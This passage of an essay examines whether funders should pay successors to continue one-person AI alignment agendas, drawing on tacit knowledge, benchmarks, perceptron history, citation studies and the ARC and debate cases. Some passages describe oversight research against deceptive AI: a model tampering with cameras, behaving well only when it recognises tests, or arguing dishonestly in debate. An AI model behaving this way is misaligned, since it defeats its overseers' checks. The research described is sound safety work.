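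The laser builders could also easily tell whether they had succeeded, an advantage most theoretical alignment researchers lack. A working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. When Collins turned to gravitational-wave detectors, he could not tell which laboratories had a working one, because physicists were still arguing about whether a working detector should be detecting anything. Similarly, no experiment will show whether a successor to a theoretical agenda has acquired the champion's judgement. The best available check is for the champion to watch the successor make decisions, which is possible only while both are working on the agenda.

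Tacit knowledge therefore strengthens the case for a successor, although the dilution argument uses it as a premise against adding people. If documents could preserve an agenda, a funder could pay the champion to spend a few months writing everything down instead of paying a second salary. The compiler and laser cases suggest that the documents would still leave much out. The fall in collaborators' output after a star's death also suggests this, since they could still read everything the star had published.

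### Whether AI models could supply the judgement

The originator's judgement would matter less if an AI model could replace it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark supplies the problem, so it tests only how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results.

Each of the eight tasks is an open-ended problem in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports the result. That agent is the same in every run, so differences in programming skill do not affect the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The 24 human experts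 worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert takes 20 hours of processor time and a model takes 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

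On problems of this kind, the best model already chooses experiments more efficiently than good human researchers. But someone directing a conceptual agenda has to decide which problem to spend the next few years on, and usually has no score to check that decision against. TasteVal does not test this kind of decision. Its tasks also give quick and reliable feedback, which Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge may make models look better than they would in frontier research.

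They ran a partial check by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted this harder version, so the lower figure probably understates the model's performance relative to theirs.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They used a model to classify 540 of the solutions submitted by models and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human solutions had one either, so the result may reflect tasks that reward skilled use of known methods rather than a limit on AI. An agenda such as tiling agents depends more on finding concepts that nobody has yet defined, and TasteVal provides little evidence about that.

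The TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing the judgement a champion needs, because models must pick the better of two safety research proposals. Its 92 pairs were chosen because researchers had strong and clearly different opinions of the two proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and most models did little better than guessing. These results date from August 2026, and newer models may do better.

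Even a perfect score on TASTE would not qualify a model to replace a champion. The benchmark uses experienced researchers' preferences as its right answers and favours cases where those researchers agree. A champion is most useful when they disagree with colleagues, and the benchmark tends to leave those cases out. A model that had perfectly learned the field's consensus might therefore give bad advice on an agenda that rests on unusual assumptions.

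AI tools weaken the case for hiring assistants. A champion can now describe an experiment and have an agent carry it out, as researchers did in TasteVal, without spending months training a junior colleague. But a champion who works this way may have no colleague learning to direct the agenda, so key-person risk could rise even as the output improves. A funder that pays for a second person should look for someone who could eventually lead the work, since execution is becoming easier to hand to AI.

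### Where newcomers take the work

It is plausible that newcomers pull an agenda towards easy, publishable questions, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Naur's compiler is probably the closest case. The second group's patches would have worked, and only someone who understood the design could see what was wrong with them. Similarly, a new researcher might prove a theorem that is correct and publishable but no longer serves the purpose the champion had for it.

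Arb Research's review gives a reason to expect some drift in alignment research agendas. Arb tried to include early-stage ideas that are hard to explain, but admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things somebody could already write a paper about. A newcomer who learns the field from public sources will therefore see more of these problems than of the obscure ones a champion may be working on. However, this does not show that newcomers change an agenda after they join it.

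Researchers may also follow their own interests, whether or not these lead to easy papers. The review quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he rarely gets to decide what anyone works on, because researchers will work on what they want to. If he has little control over researchers his company pays, a lone champion with a small grant is unlikely to have much more.

Evidence from the life sciences is mixed. Outsiders who entered a subfield after its star scientist died tended to take approaches other than the star's, though they did not turn to trivial problems. But these outsiders had arrived independently and had no duty to continue anyone's programme. A successor who has worked with the champion for two years, and who chose the agenda knowing what it involved, should be less likely to abandon its approach.

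The length of funding probably matters as well. A junior researcher on a one-year grant needs results by the end of it, so it is sensible for them to choose a problem they can finish in time. Someone with several years of secure funding can spend the first year learning what the champion thinks is important. If drift comes mainly from short grants, it is a reason to offer longer grants and only a weak reason not to hire.

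### How much time a second person takes

Helping others can interrupt an originator's work. One inventor of the gas laser told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his development programme for a year. He calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement. The British laboratory that helped most of the others also became harder to reach as enquiries increased.

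Both burdens came from large numbers of outsiders, and a knowledgeable colleague could have taken on some of the lectures and calls. One close collaborator makes smaller and more predictable demands on the originator's time. Two people have one working relationship to maintain, while a team of ten has up to 45, so the time spent keeping everyone informed can grow much faster than the team. The risk of dilution is therefore a good reason for a funder not to expand a one-person agenda to ten people, but a much weaker reason not to add one person.

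A collaborator can also save the champion time by catching mistakes, as Seth Herd did for Byrnes. A champion who works alone has to find them or wait for a stranger to read the work closely enough. But the champion has to teach the newcomer first, and in a difficult theoretical agenda could lose many months to this before the newcomer can catch any mistakes.

Research on team size gives some support to keeping teams small. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. A paper counted as more disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the work it built on. Small teams produced more disruptive work by this measure, while large teams more often developed existing ideas.

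Critics of the measure object that it depends partly on citation habits. The more references a paper lists, the more likely a later paper that cites it will also cite one of those references, which lowers the first paper's score whatever its content. The study also defines a team as the people who produced a single paper or product, but two people can share an agenda and publish separately. A successor who writes papers alone would make the agenda less dependent on its champion without making any of these teams larger.

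## Whether an agenda that dies with its champion has been shown to be weak

The selection argument, that an agenda nobody continues is less promising, is strongest when applied to the champion's coauthors and former students. They understand the agenda best and have already taken the time to learn it. If it were promising, one of them could take it over with almost no competition and get the credit for later results. When all of them choose to work on something else, they are judging the agenda with years of their own careers at stake.

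A funder usually knows less about the agenda than the researchers who chose not to continue it. If the funder pays for a successor, the agenda could last for years even though nobody would work on it for its own sake. Young fields produce many wrong ideas, and continuing to fund them all leaves less money and talent for the good ones.

The argument resembles the case for efficient stock markets. Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *Death of the Salesman, but not the Sales Force*, compare a scientist who builds on a neglected idea to an investor who buys an underpriced share. If enough scientists looked for neglected ideas, no good one would stay neglected for long. But they explain why this often fails. An investor who buys a whole company can collect its profits whatever others think of it, while a scientist who takes up an unpopular idea still has to convince other scientists,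 which may take longer than a career. Because nobody can read everything, many scientists also never learn that the neglected idea exists.

### How much a missing successor should change a funder's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong the selection argument is in different circumstances. In an invented example, 20 of 100 agendas are good and 80 are weak. If their champions leave, 60% of the good agendas and 90% of the weak ones find no successor, which leaves 12 good agendas and 72 weak ones without one. A funder who knows only that an agenda found no successor should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is good from 20% to 12 in 84, or about 14%.

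Now suppose that a funder had openly offered a paid post to anyone able to continue each agenda, and only 20% of the good agendas would still have had no successor. The chance that an agenda without a successor is good then drops to about 5%. But if hardly anyone could have continued any of the agendas, the lack of a successor is almost no evidence of whether an agenda is good.

| Circumstances | No successor if good | No successor if weak | Chance that an agenda without a successor is good |
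|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing was almost impossible | 95% | 99% | 19% |
| Continuing was possible but nobody offered a post | 60% | 90% | 14% |
| A funder openly offered a paid post | 20% | 90% | 5% |

A funder can therefore learn most from an agenda's abandonment when researchers could have continued it. The selection argument depends on researchers choosing freely, but a researcher who needs a grant to continue and cannot get one has not freely chosen to stop.

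The number of people able to continue the agenda also matters. Suppose an agenda has a 20% chance of being good, and each qualified researcher has a 10% chance of taking it up if it is good and a 2% chance if it is weak. If 20 qualified people all decline, the chance that the agenda is good falls to about 4%. If only two people are qualified and both decline, it falls only to about 17%. An agenda that one person has developed alone may have no more than two qualified successors, so their lack of interest is weak evidence against it. Even 20 refusals are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests if the researchers are following the same fashion or relying on the same critic.

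Some people will take a paid post for the salary, which makes it a less reliable test of an agenda. If pay raised the share of weak agendas that find a successor from 10% to 40%, an unfilled post would still be strong evidence that an agenda is weak, leaving about an 8% chance that it is good. But a filled post would be weaker evidence that the agenda is good. An agenda whose successor took a paid post would have a 33% chance of being good, compared with 50% for one that somebody continued without being offered a post.

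Nobody has yet tested whether other researchers would take over an agenda whose champion is still working. Brain-like AGI safety has one main researcher, but that does not mean others have considered taking it over and declined. A funder who advertised for a successor before the champion left would learn something about the agenda even if nobody suitable applied.

### What the champion's reason for leaving reveals

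The champion's departure and the lack of a successor are separate pieces of evidence about an agenda's quality. A sudden death is not evidence either way. If the champion left for a better job, that is weak evidence against the agenda, since champions who expect a breakthrough soon are probably less willing to leave. But the champion may have left for higher pay or to live somewhere else.

When a champion leaves because the money has run out, the funder's reasons for ending support say more about the agenda's merit than the departure does. If the funder studied the results and found them disappointing, that judgement is worth considering, but a funder who closed a whole programme because of a change in policy has not judged the agenda at all. In either case, the lack of money may also explain why there was no successor, so a new funder should not count the departure and the lack of a successor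 as independent signs of weakness.

A disproof is the most informative reason for an agenda to end, but only for the claims it covers. If someone proves that the agenda's central goal is impossible, few people should continue it, but if the proof rules out only one method, a successor may be able to use another.

A champion's loss of belief in an agenda is also strong evidence that it is weak, because champions know their agendas better than anyone and usually have reasons to keep defending them. The evidence is most useful when the champion can name the obstacle that changed their mind, since other researchers can then check whether it is real. Someone who is tired after ten years without recognition may also say they have lost faith, but that is much weaker evidence.

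### How perceptron research stopped

The history of neural networks illustrates each of these reasons. A neural network consists of many simple connected units. It learns from examples, through a procedure that adjusts the strengths of its connections when it gives a wrong answer. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. The main rival approach was symbolic AI, which gives a computer explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

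In 1969 two supporters of symbolic AI, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the perceptron's limits. They showed that perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections had serious trouble with some tasks that seem simple, such as telling whether a figure is in one piece. They had no such proof for networks with more layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they said that testing this judgement was an important research problem. Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless.

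Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three main American groups had left the field before Minsky and Papert's book came out. The group at SRI, a research institute in California, stopped its neural network work in 1966 when funding ran out, and moved into robotics. Bernard Widrow, who led the other group, had trouble with his neural network machines in the mid-1960s and then successfully applied his learning method to antennas and telephone systems. He told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert's results were mostly irrelevant because his own machines were far more sophisticated than those they had analysed, but he saw no practical reason to return to the field to argue the point.

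The neuroscientist David Marr published work on neural networks from 1969 to 1971, but later lost faith in the approach and wrote that something important had been missing. He thought researchers first had to understand what task the brain was performing, independently of the mechanism that performed it. This was a serious objection to studying the brain only through its neurons, but it did not imply that networks with several layers would never learn anything useful.

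Rosenblatt never gave up. Until his final years, he worked on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday. By then he had been short of money for years, and a colleague at Cornell said that his grants had "melted like summer snow". The navy office could give him tens of thousands of dollars. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it preferred symbolic AI. In the budget for 1970, Congress also required the Pentagon's research to have direct military relevance.

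In 1971, the selection argument would have wrongly dismissed neural networks, because their best-known champion was dead and most of the people who understood his work had moved on. That was weak evidence against the approach, since researchers who continued had to do without the money that symbolic AI laboratories could get. Many of those who stayed away were also relying on the same book, and its conclusion about networks with several layers was a guess.

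Newcomers had another reason to stay away. Minsky later said that he and Papert had spent a year too long on the book and proved all the easy conjectures, which left nothing for students to do. By his account, ten years then passed without another significant paper on the subject. An agenda can run out of problems that students can solve while its most important problem is still open.

Olazaran takes the criticism of this episode further, arguing that the technical superiority of symbolic AI could not have ended the controversy because researchers recognised that superiority only once the controversy was over. His later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), re-examines Minsky and Papert's proofs and arguments and traces the standard account of the debate to the institutional success of symbolic AI. His explanation of the standard account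 is convincing, but his claim about technical superiority comes from his sociological method, and he did not test it.

His own interviews suggest that technical problems mattered a lot. Nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for Rosenblatt's navy funding, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Marvin Denicoff, also at the navy office, said that a funding programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress in the first few years, and that he had often heard researchers ask for just one more year and one more million dollars.

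Perceptron research may therefore have been both promising and a poor use of a large sum in 1971. Paying one or two people to keep working on how to train networks with several layers would have cost far less than building the large machine Rosenblatt wanted. Nobody can know whether they would have found the answer sooner, but they would have preserved some of his group's knowledge while computers improved.

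### How neural networks came back

A few researchers continued working on neural networks in the 1970s. Olazaran names twelve in Europe, the United States and Japan, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, and says his list is incomplete. They were scattered, much of their work belonged to neuroscience or psychology, and they had little influence on AI. A funder who looked only at the main American AI laboratories could easily have missed them.

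In 1979 Hinton and James Anderson, another of the twelve, organised a meeting in California that helped start the Parallel Distributed Processing group. Its members developed a version of back-propagation, a method that works backwards from a network's errors to calculate how to adjust the connections in each layer. This addressed the problem that the perceptron researchers had been unable to solve. Computers had also become much cheaper, and symbolic AI was having little success with tasks such as speech recognition. By the time the group published its two main volumes in 1986, neural networks were again a serious rival to symbolic AI.

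They still went through periods of doubt and scarce funding. Hinton moved to Toronto and in 1987 became a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which helped pay for his work. According to CIFAR's own history of this support, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception in 2004. Hinton directed it until 2013, according to his CIFAR profile, *Geoffrey Hinton*. The programme still runs as Learning in Machines & Brains.

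The programme brought together researchers from several institutions and trained new ones. Its first summer school, in 2005, lasted a week and had 28 participants. The timetable of a later one, CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), includes tutorials by Hinton on training deep generative models and by Bengio on deep architectures. Participants could question the leading researchers in person, which Naur and Collins found to be the best way to pass on tacit knowledge. More than 2,700 people have attended the school.

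Since 2010, neural networks have had spectacular success in image recognition and automatic translation (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, *Neurons spike back*, 2018). Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, another early member of the CIFAR programme, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

It is hard to tell how much of this CIFAR caused. Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* credits the programme with pioneering deep learning, but CIFAR and Brain Canada both raise money for research and so have reason to overstate what it achieves. Back-propagation was already well known by 2004, and later success also depended on faster computers and larger datasets.

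The CIFAR programme is a better argument for supporting researchers who want to continue an agenda than for hiring people to revive one that nobody wants. Hinton and his colleagues had already chosen to work on neural networks when few others would, and CIFAR made it easier for them to continue without overriding the choices of the people who understood the work best. If an alignment agenda has a willing successor who lacks only a salary, the selection argument gives a funder little reason not to fund them.

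### Why famous revivals are a biased sample

People remember neural networks because researchers returned to them. Thousands of other abandoned ideas were never revived, and few historians write about them. The revival of neural networks shows that a good agenda can lose most of its researchers, but not what share of abandoned agendas are good, which a funder would need to know.

Suppose 100 agendas lose their champions and find no successor, and 14 of them are good. If seven of the good ones later revive and none of the weak ones do, every famous example will be a good agenda that people wrongly abandoned. Those examples would be the same if 500 agendas, rather than 93, had never revived. To estimate what share of such agendas are good, a researcher would have to list agendas when their champions leave and follow all of them, including the obscure ones.

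People remember Rosenblatt's work selectively. In the 1960s he also ran experiments on transferring memories between rats and studied how to detect planets around other stars from changes in starlight. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets this way, but the memory experiments are now a curiosity. Someone who knows only about the perceptron might conclude that other researchers should have continued whatever Rosenblatt was working on when he died.

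A revival also changes how people tell a field's history. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history of neural networks had given him a role in a romantic fairy tale, and thought this story added to the excitement around the revived field. He was defending his own part in that history, but he had a point, because a story about a lonely researcher is more attractive when the researcher turns out to be right. Supporters of small alignment agendas may find such stories especially appealing.

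### How often scientists recognise papers late

Citation databases avoid some of this bias because they include papers that nobody remembers. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) studied 22 million papers published over more than a century. A sleeping beauty is a paper that gets little notice for a long time and then attracts many citations.

Ke and colleagues gave each paper a score called the beauty coefficient. They drew a straight line on a graph from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the best one, they calculated how far the paper's citations fell below the line, then divided that gap by the year's citations, or by one if there were none. The score is the sum of the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. A paper with no citations until its tenth year,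 when it reaches a peak of ten, scores 45. If the same peak came in the twentieth year, the score would be 95.

The scores showed no clear gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and Ke and colleagues conclude that late recognition is not exceptional. It is still not common, because the great majority of papers had low scores. A paper with no citations before its tenth year and ten in that year scores 45, which is enough to put it in the top 1%.

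Some of the extreme cases had excellent advocates. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published their paper questioning quantum mechanics in 1935, but by this measure its citations didn't take off until 1994. Ke and colleagues suggest that a topic can be premature even when the people writing about it are already famous. A successor might have done little for such a paper until physicists had a use for it.

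The eventual users often came from other fields. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, for example, began to draw many citations only in 2002. When a discipline ignores one of its own papers, that may be weak evidence about the paper's value to other fields. If the eventual users of an alignment agenda would be neuroscientists or economists, other alignment researchers may be the wrong people to ask about its value.

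Earlier researchers were more sceptical. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield examined about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded in 2004 that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years (reported in Mir and Ausloos, 2025, *Forsaking your own*). The two findings are compatible if late recognition happens to a small share of a very large number of papers. For a funder, this means that years of neglect are a bad sign on average, though there can be exceptions.

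Garfield, who founded the main citation database, was one of the exceptions. He introduced the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 paper and promoted the idea for years in a magazine he owned. Between 1980 and 1993, he cited the paper 19 times, while everyone else combined cited it five times. Interest grew only after Anthony van Raan named the phenomenon "sleeping beauties" in 2004, without citing Garfield's paper. Even a well-known champion who controls a publication cannot guarantee that others will take up an idea, and a new name from someone else may attract more interest.

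*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) cites an earlier finding by van Raan that a neglected paper's chance of being rediscovered falls rapidly the longer it goes with almost no citations. The length of neglect mattered less for papers that were still cited occasionally. This is a correlation, and better papers may attract more citations while they are neglected. But it agrees with the history of neural networks, in which a small amount of work continued before the revival.

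A dormant paper is also easier to revive than a dormant agenda. Pearson's method was complete when he published it, so anyone could use it a century later. Much of the knowledge behind a half-finished alignment theory is tacit, so the theory could lose value every year that nobody works on it.

### Whether attention depends on an advocate

The selection argument also assumes that researchers judge ideas on their merits. If attention depends heavily on who promotes an idea, an agenda could fade because it has lost its advocate. Economists can use scientists' deaths to test this, since a death doesn't change the content of papers already in print.

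*Death of the salesman but not the sales force* (Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan, 2019) compared citations to papers by 720 elite life scientists who died prematurely with citations to equivalent papers by scientists who were still alive. If authors are the main promoters of their own work, citations should fall when those authors can no longer give talks or teach courses about it. If colleagues matter more, citations could rise as friends and former students write obituaries and hold memorial events.

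Citations rose for a long time, especially for scientists who died young and for papers that had previously received little attention. Most of the increase seems to be due to a surge of efforts by the dead scientists' associates to honour their work. The associates may have been more persuasive than the scientists had been, because readers expect authors to praise their own papers.

This finding weakens the selection argument, because low interest in a paper isn't a reliable measure of its quality if obituaries can raise that interest for years. But it doesn't show that the papers deserved more attention. Some of the new citations may have been tributes, and the number before the death could have reflected the papers' quality better.

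A champion's old papers can also gain citations while fewer people continue the research behind them. In their study of subfields, Azoulay and colleagues found that collaborators published less after a star's death.

The increase in citations gives little reason to expect the same for small alignment agendas. The life scientists were eminent and had many associates to promote their work, whereas an agenda with one researcher may have almost nobody. A champion who leaves for a job at an AI company also won't have an obituary or a memorial conference, so the agenda could lose its main advocate without gaining new ones.

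## What happened to alignment agendas whose leaders moved on

Several well-known alignment researchers have changed jobs since late 2023, and what happened to the work they left is a rough test of the dilution and selection arguments. If the dilution argument is right and an originator's judgement is hard to replace, we would expect the colleagues who stay to drift towards easier problems. If the selection argument is right, we would expect people who understand an agenda to drop it when it is weak and continue it when it is promising.

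### The Alignment Research Center without Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after running a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His government profile, NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, lists his duties as designing and running tests of leading AI models, which is very different work from ARC's mathematical research. Jacob Hilton led the research at ARC while Christiano was away.

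ARC starts from the belief that surprising behaviour in any computation has a reason. Mathematicians, for example, believe there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two because there would be if primes were scattered at random, though no one has proved it. ARC wanted a formal language for such arguments and an algorithm that would write one about a neural network while the network trained. These heuristic explanations would be too long and strange for people to read, but software could use them to check the model. For example, an AI system that guards a diamond and reports through cameras could protect the diamond or tamper with the cameras, and the picture would look the same. An explanation of how the picture was produced might show which had happened.

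David Matolcsi worked on this agenda from October 2023 to January 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he recounts that he volunteered early on to write public explanations of it but could never describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it most fully. He kept postponing the articles until after he had quit, and he takes much of the blame for how little ARC had published about its plans. He had supportive managers and fifteen months in the job, so even close contact with an agenda's originators does not always produce a successor.

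Matolcsi's main objection concerns facts that have no explanation inside the model. A model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama" because of events in the world, and anyone analyzing the model has to take this as given. But if ARC accepts some facts without explanation, it might also accept "the model behaves well when asked", and a deceptive model would pass. He also worried that an algorithm looking for the deepest explanation could use its whole budget on explanations the model itself doesn't know, and never reach the deception. For example, a model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity connects them, and the algorithm could end up working out Newton's law of gravity.

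He put the chance of ARC's ambitious plan working at about 0%, and says this is why he left. By his account, his colleagues usually said 10 to 20%.

### How ARC changed its goal

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the narrower goal of predicting a network's average output more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe detector that raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and analyzing the network shows that they are independent. The chance of an alarm is then one in 10¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate that chance, while estimating each condition separately would take about three million.

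ARC also requires the method to be mechanistic, a term it defines only loosely. Roughly, the method may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but a researcher tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic method would answer 100/2ⁿ until someone explained the pattern. This is a sensible precaution, even if it looks perverse, because a model may behave well in tests only because it has recognised them as tests.

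The new goal rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network's list of parameters, that lets a mechanistic method do at least as well as sampling in the same time. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N, so the mechanistic method's error should be no larger than that. Because an explanation could meet this standard by containing the answer to a question fixed in advance, ARC asks that it help with randomly chosen questions about the network instead.

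ARC moved to simpler networks after disappointing results on language models with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports that methods that examined the models' internals still did worse than methods that treated them as black boxes.

The approach succeeded on simple, untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) presented an algorithm that starts from the known distribution of inputs and works out how each layer changes it. The algorithm tracks averages, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. They proved that, for a network of fixed depth and width *n*, the best version reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling. In tests at a width of 256,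 it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, sampling did better than the most detailed version of the algorithm.

The algorithm was especially good at estimating rare events, which matter most for safety. Its typical error was under 30% even for events that random testing with the same amount of compute would have only about a 1% chance of seeing. But its guarantees apply only to untrained networks, and real AI systems are trained. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem.

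Christiano and two coauthors introduced the cumulant technique in 2022, and Eric Neyman and others at ARC posed the matching conjecture in 2025. The team therefore combined Christiano's method with a goal it set while he was in government. He still had some involvement, though, as a joint senior author of the 2026 paper, which came out before he announced his return.

### What ARC's case says about dilution and selection

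A supporter of the dilution argument could read this history as drift, in which the team exchanged a grand problem for one that yields theorems and graphs and left the hardest parts for later. The physicist Mike Winer concedes this in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. One of the original aims was to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons. Winer writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how that would work, doubts that anyone else at ARC can, and says the aim has mostly been set aside for now.

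The new goal made the agenda easier to share. Winer says the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can hand work on different kinds of network to academics who already understand them, and ARC staff have opened the random-network problem to the public as a contest. But other parts of the agenda still depend on very few people. Winer thinks the most neglected part is deciding what behaviour to reward. This requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the wider field, and he says few people have both.

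Christiano, who returned as executive director in the second half of 2026, is probably the best judge of whether the agenda had strayed from its aims. He did not restore the old programme. In a reply to Matolcsi, someone newly "back at ARC", evidently Christiano, calls the 2026 answers bolder, less ambiguous and easier to prove wrong. According to the reply, ARC now intends to explain everything inside a purely computational system and to accept unexplained facts only about the outside world, so it no longer expects the problem of wasted effort to arise in the same form. Christiano was recruiting for ARC at the time, so he had reason to praise its work. Even so, he would have been unlikely to build on his colleagues' version of his idea if he thought they had diluted it.

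The ARC case gives less support to the selection argument. Matolcsi left because he had stopped believing in the agenda, and he could name the obstacles, so his departure is better evidence than most. But the plan he was judging changed within months, and when the reply appeared, he said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. A funder who hears that an insider has lost faith in an agenda should check whether the objection still applies to the team's current work.

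Christiano's *Returning to ARC* gives the agenda about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers unnecessary. He thinks neural networks very likely have good explanations, but sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is nearly as easy as training the network. If the agenda is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. This estimate is useful to a funder because few theoretical agendas come with a timeline for when they might prove wrong.

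Christiano's return has not removed the key-person risk either. He has committed to the agenda mainly for the next six months and still advises the US government one day a week. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was also joining the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit. Hilton's decision to stay may protect ARC more than any promise from Christiano could.

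### Whether debate outlived its champion

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three were at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks the more convincing one, and training rewards the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole subject, because each debater can attack the weakest step in the other's argument, and the judge then checks only that step.

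The paper supports this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge working alone can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes working out who wins many board games from a given position. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them.

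Irving took the idea with him through several jobs. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at what is now the UK AI Security Institute in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He now calls his reasons "a bad take".

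His former employer, Google DeepMind, continued the research after he left. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues there tested debates in which weaker language models judged stronger ones. Judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

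The main theoretical problem, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, was still open. A dishonest debater can support a false claim with a long chain of steps, one of which is wrong, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but can't show why, and a judge who checks a few steps will probably miss the error. The problem is serious because the honest debater might need far more computing power than the dishonest one to win.

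In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, divides a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true, and does not have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a step and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. A prover that cannot locate the flaw cannot reliably find an estimate to attack. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can now win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The most important assumption is stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. The guarantee therefore does not cover a correct argument that fails if any one of its hundred steps is slightly doubtful.

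The experiments therefore continued after Irving left DeepMind, while the theoretical work largely moved with him. Arb Research's 2025 review lists twelve outputs in its entry on using AI models to align other models. Five have "debate" in their titles, and Irving is an author of two of them, including prover-estimator debate. Separate groups wrote the other three. Brown-Cohen is the closest to a successor to Irving on the theory, since he was still at Google DeepMind in 2025 and was the first author of the theory's most important recent result. But he and Irving were still working together, so nobody has seen how he would pursue the agenda alone.

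In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a 2026 interview, Irving argues that safety researchers at AI companies overestimate how much depends on them. He says a researcher may think "I'm the only one pursuing that particular agenda", but that the company would probably take up some of the work if they left. His own case supports this, but it is much less likely to be true of someone leading an agenda on a small grant, who has no salaried colleagues with computers to continue the work.

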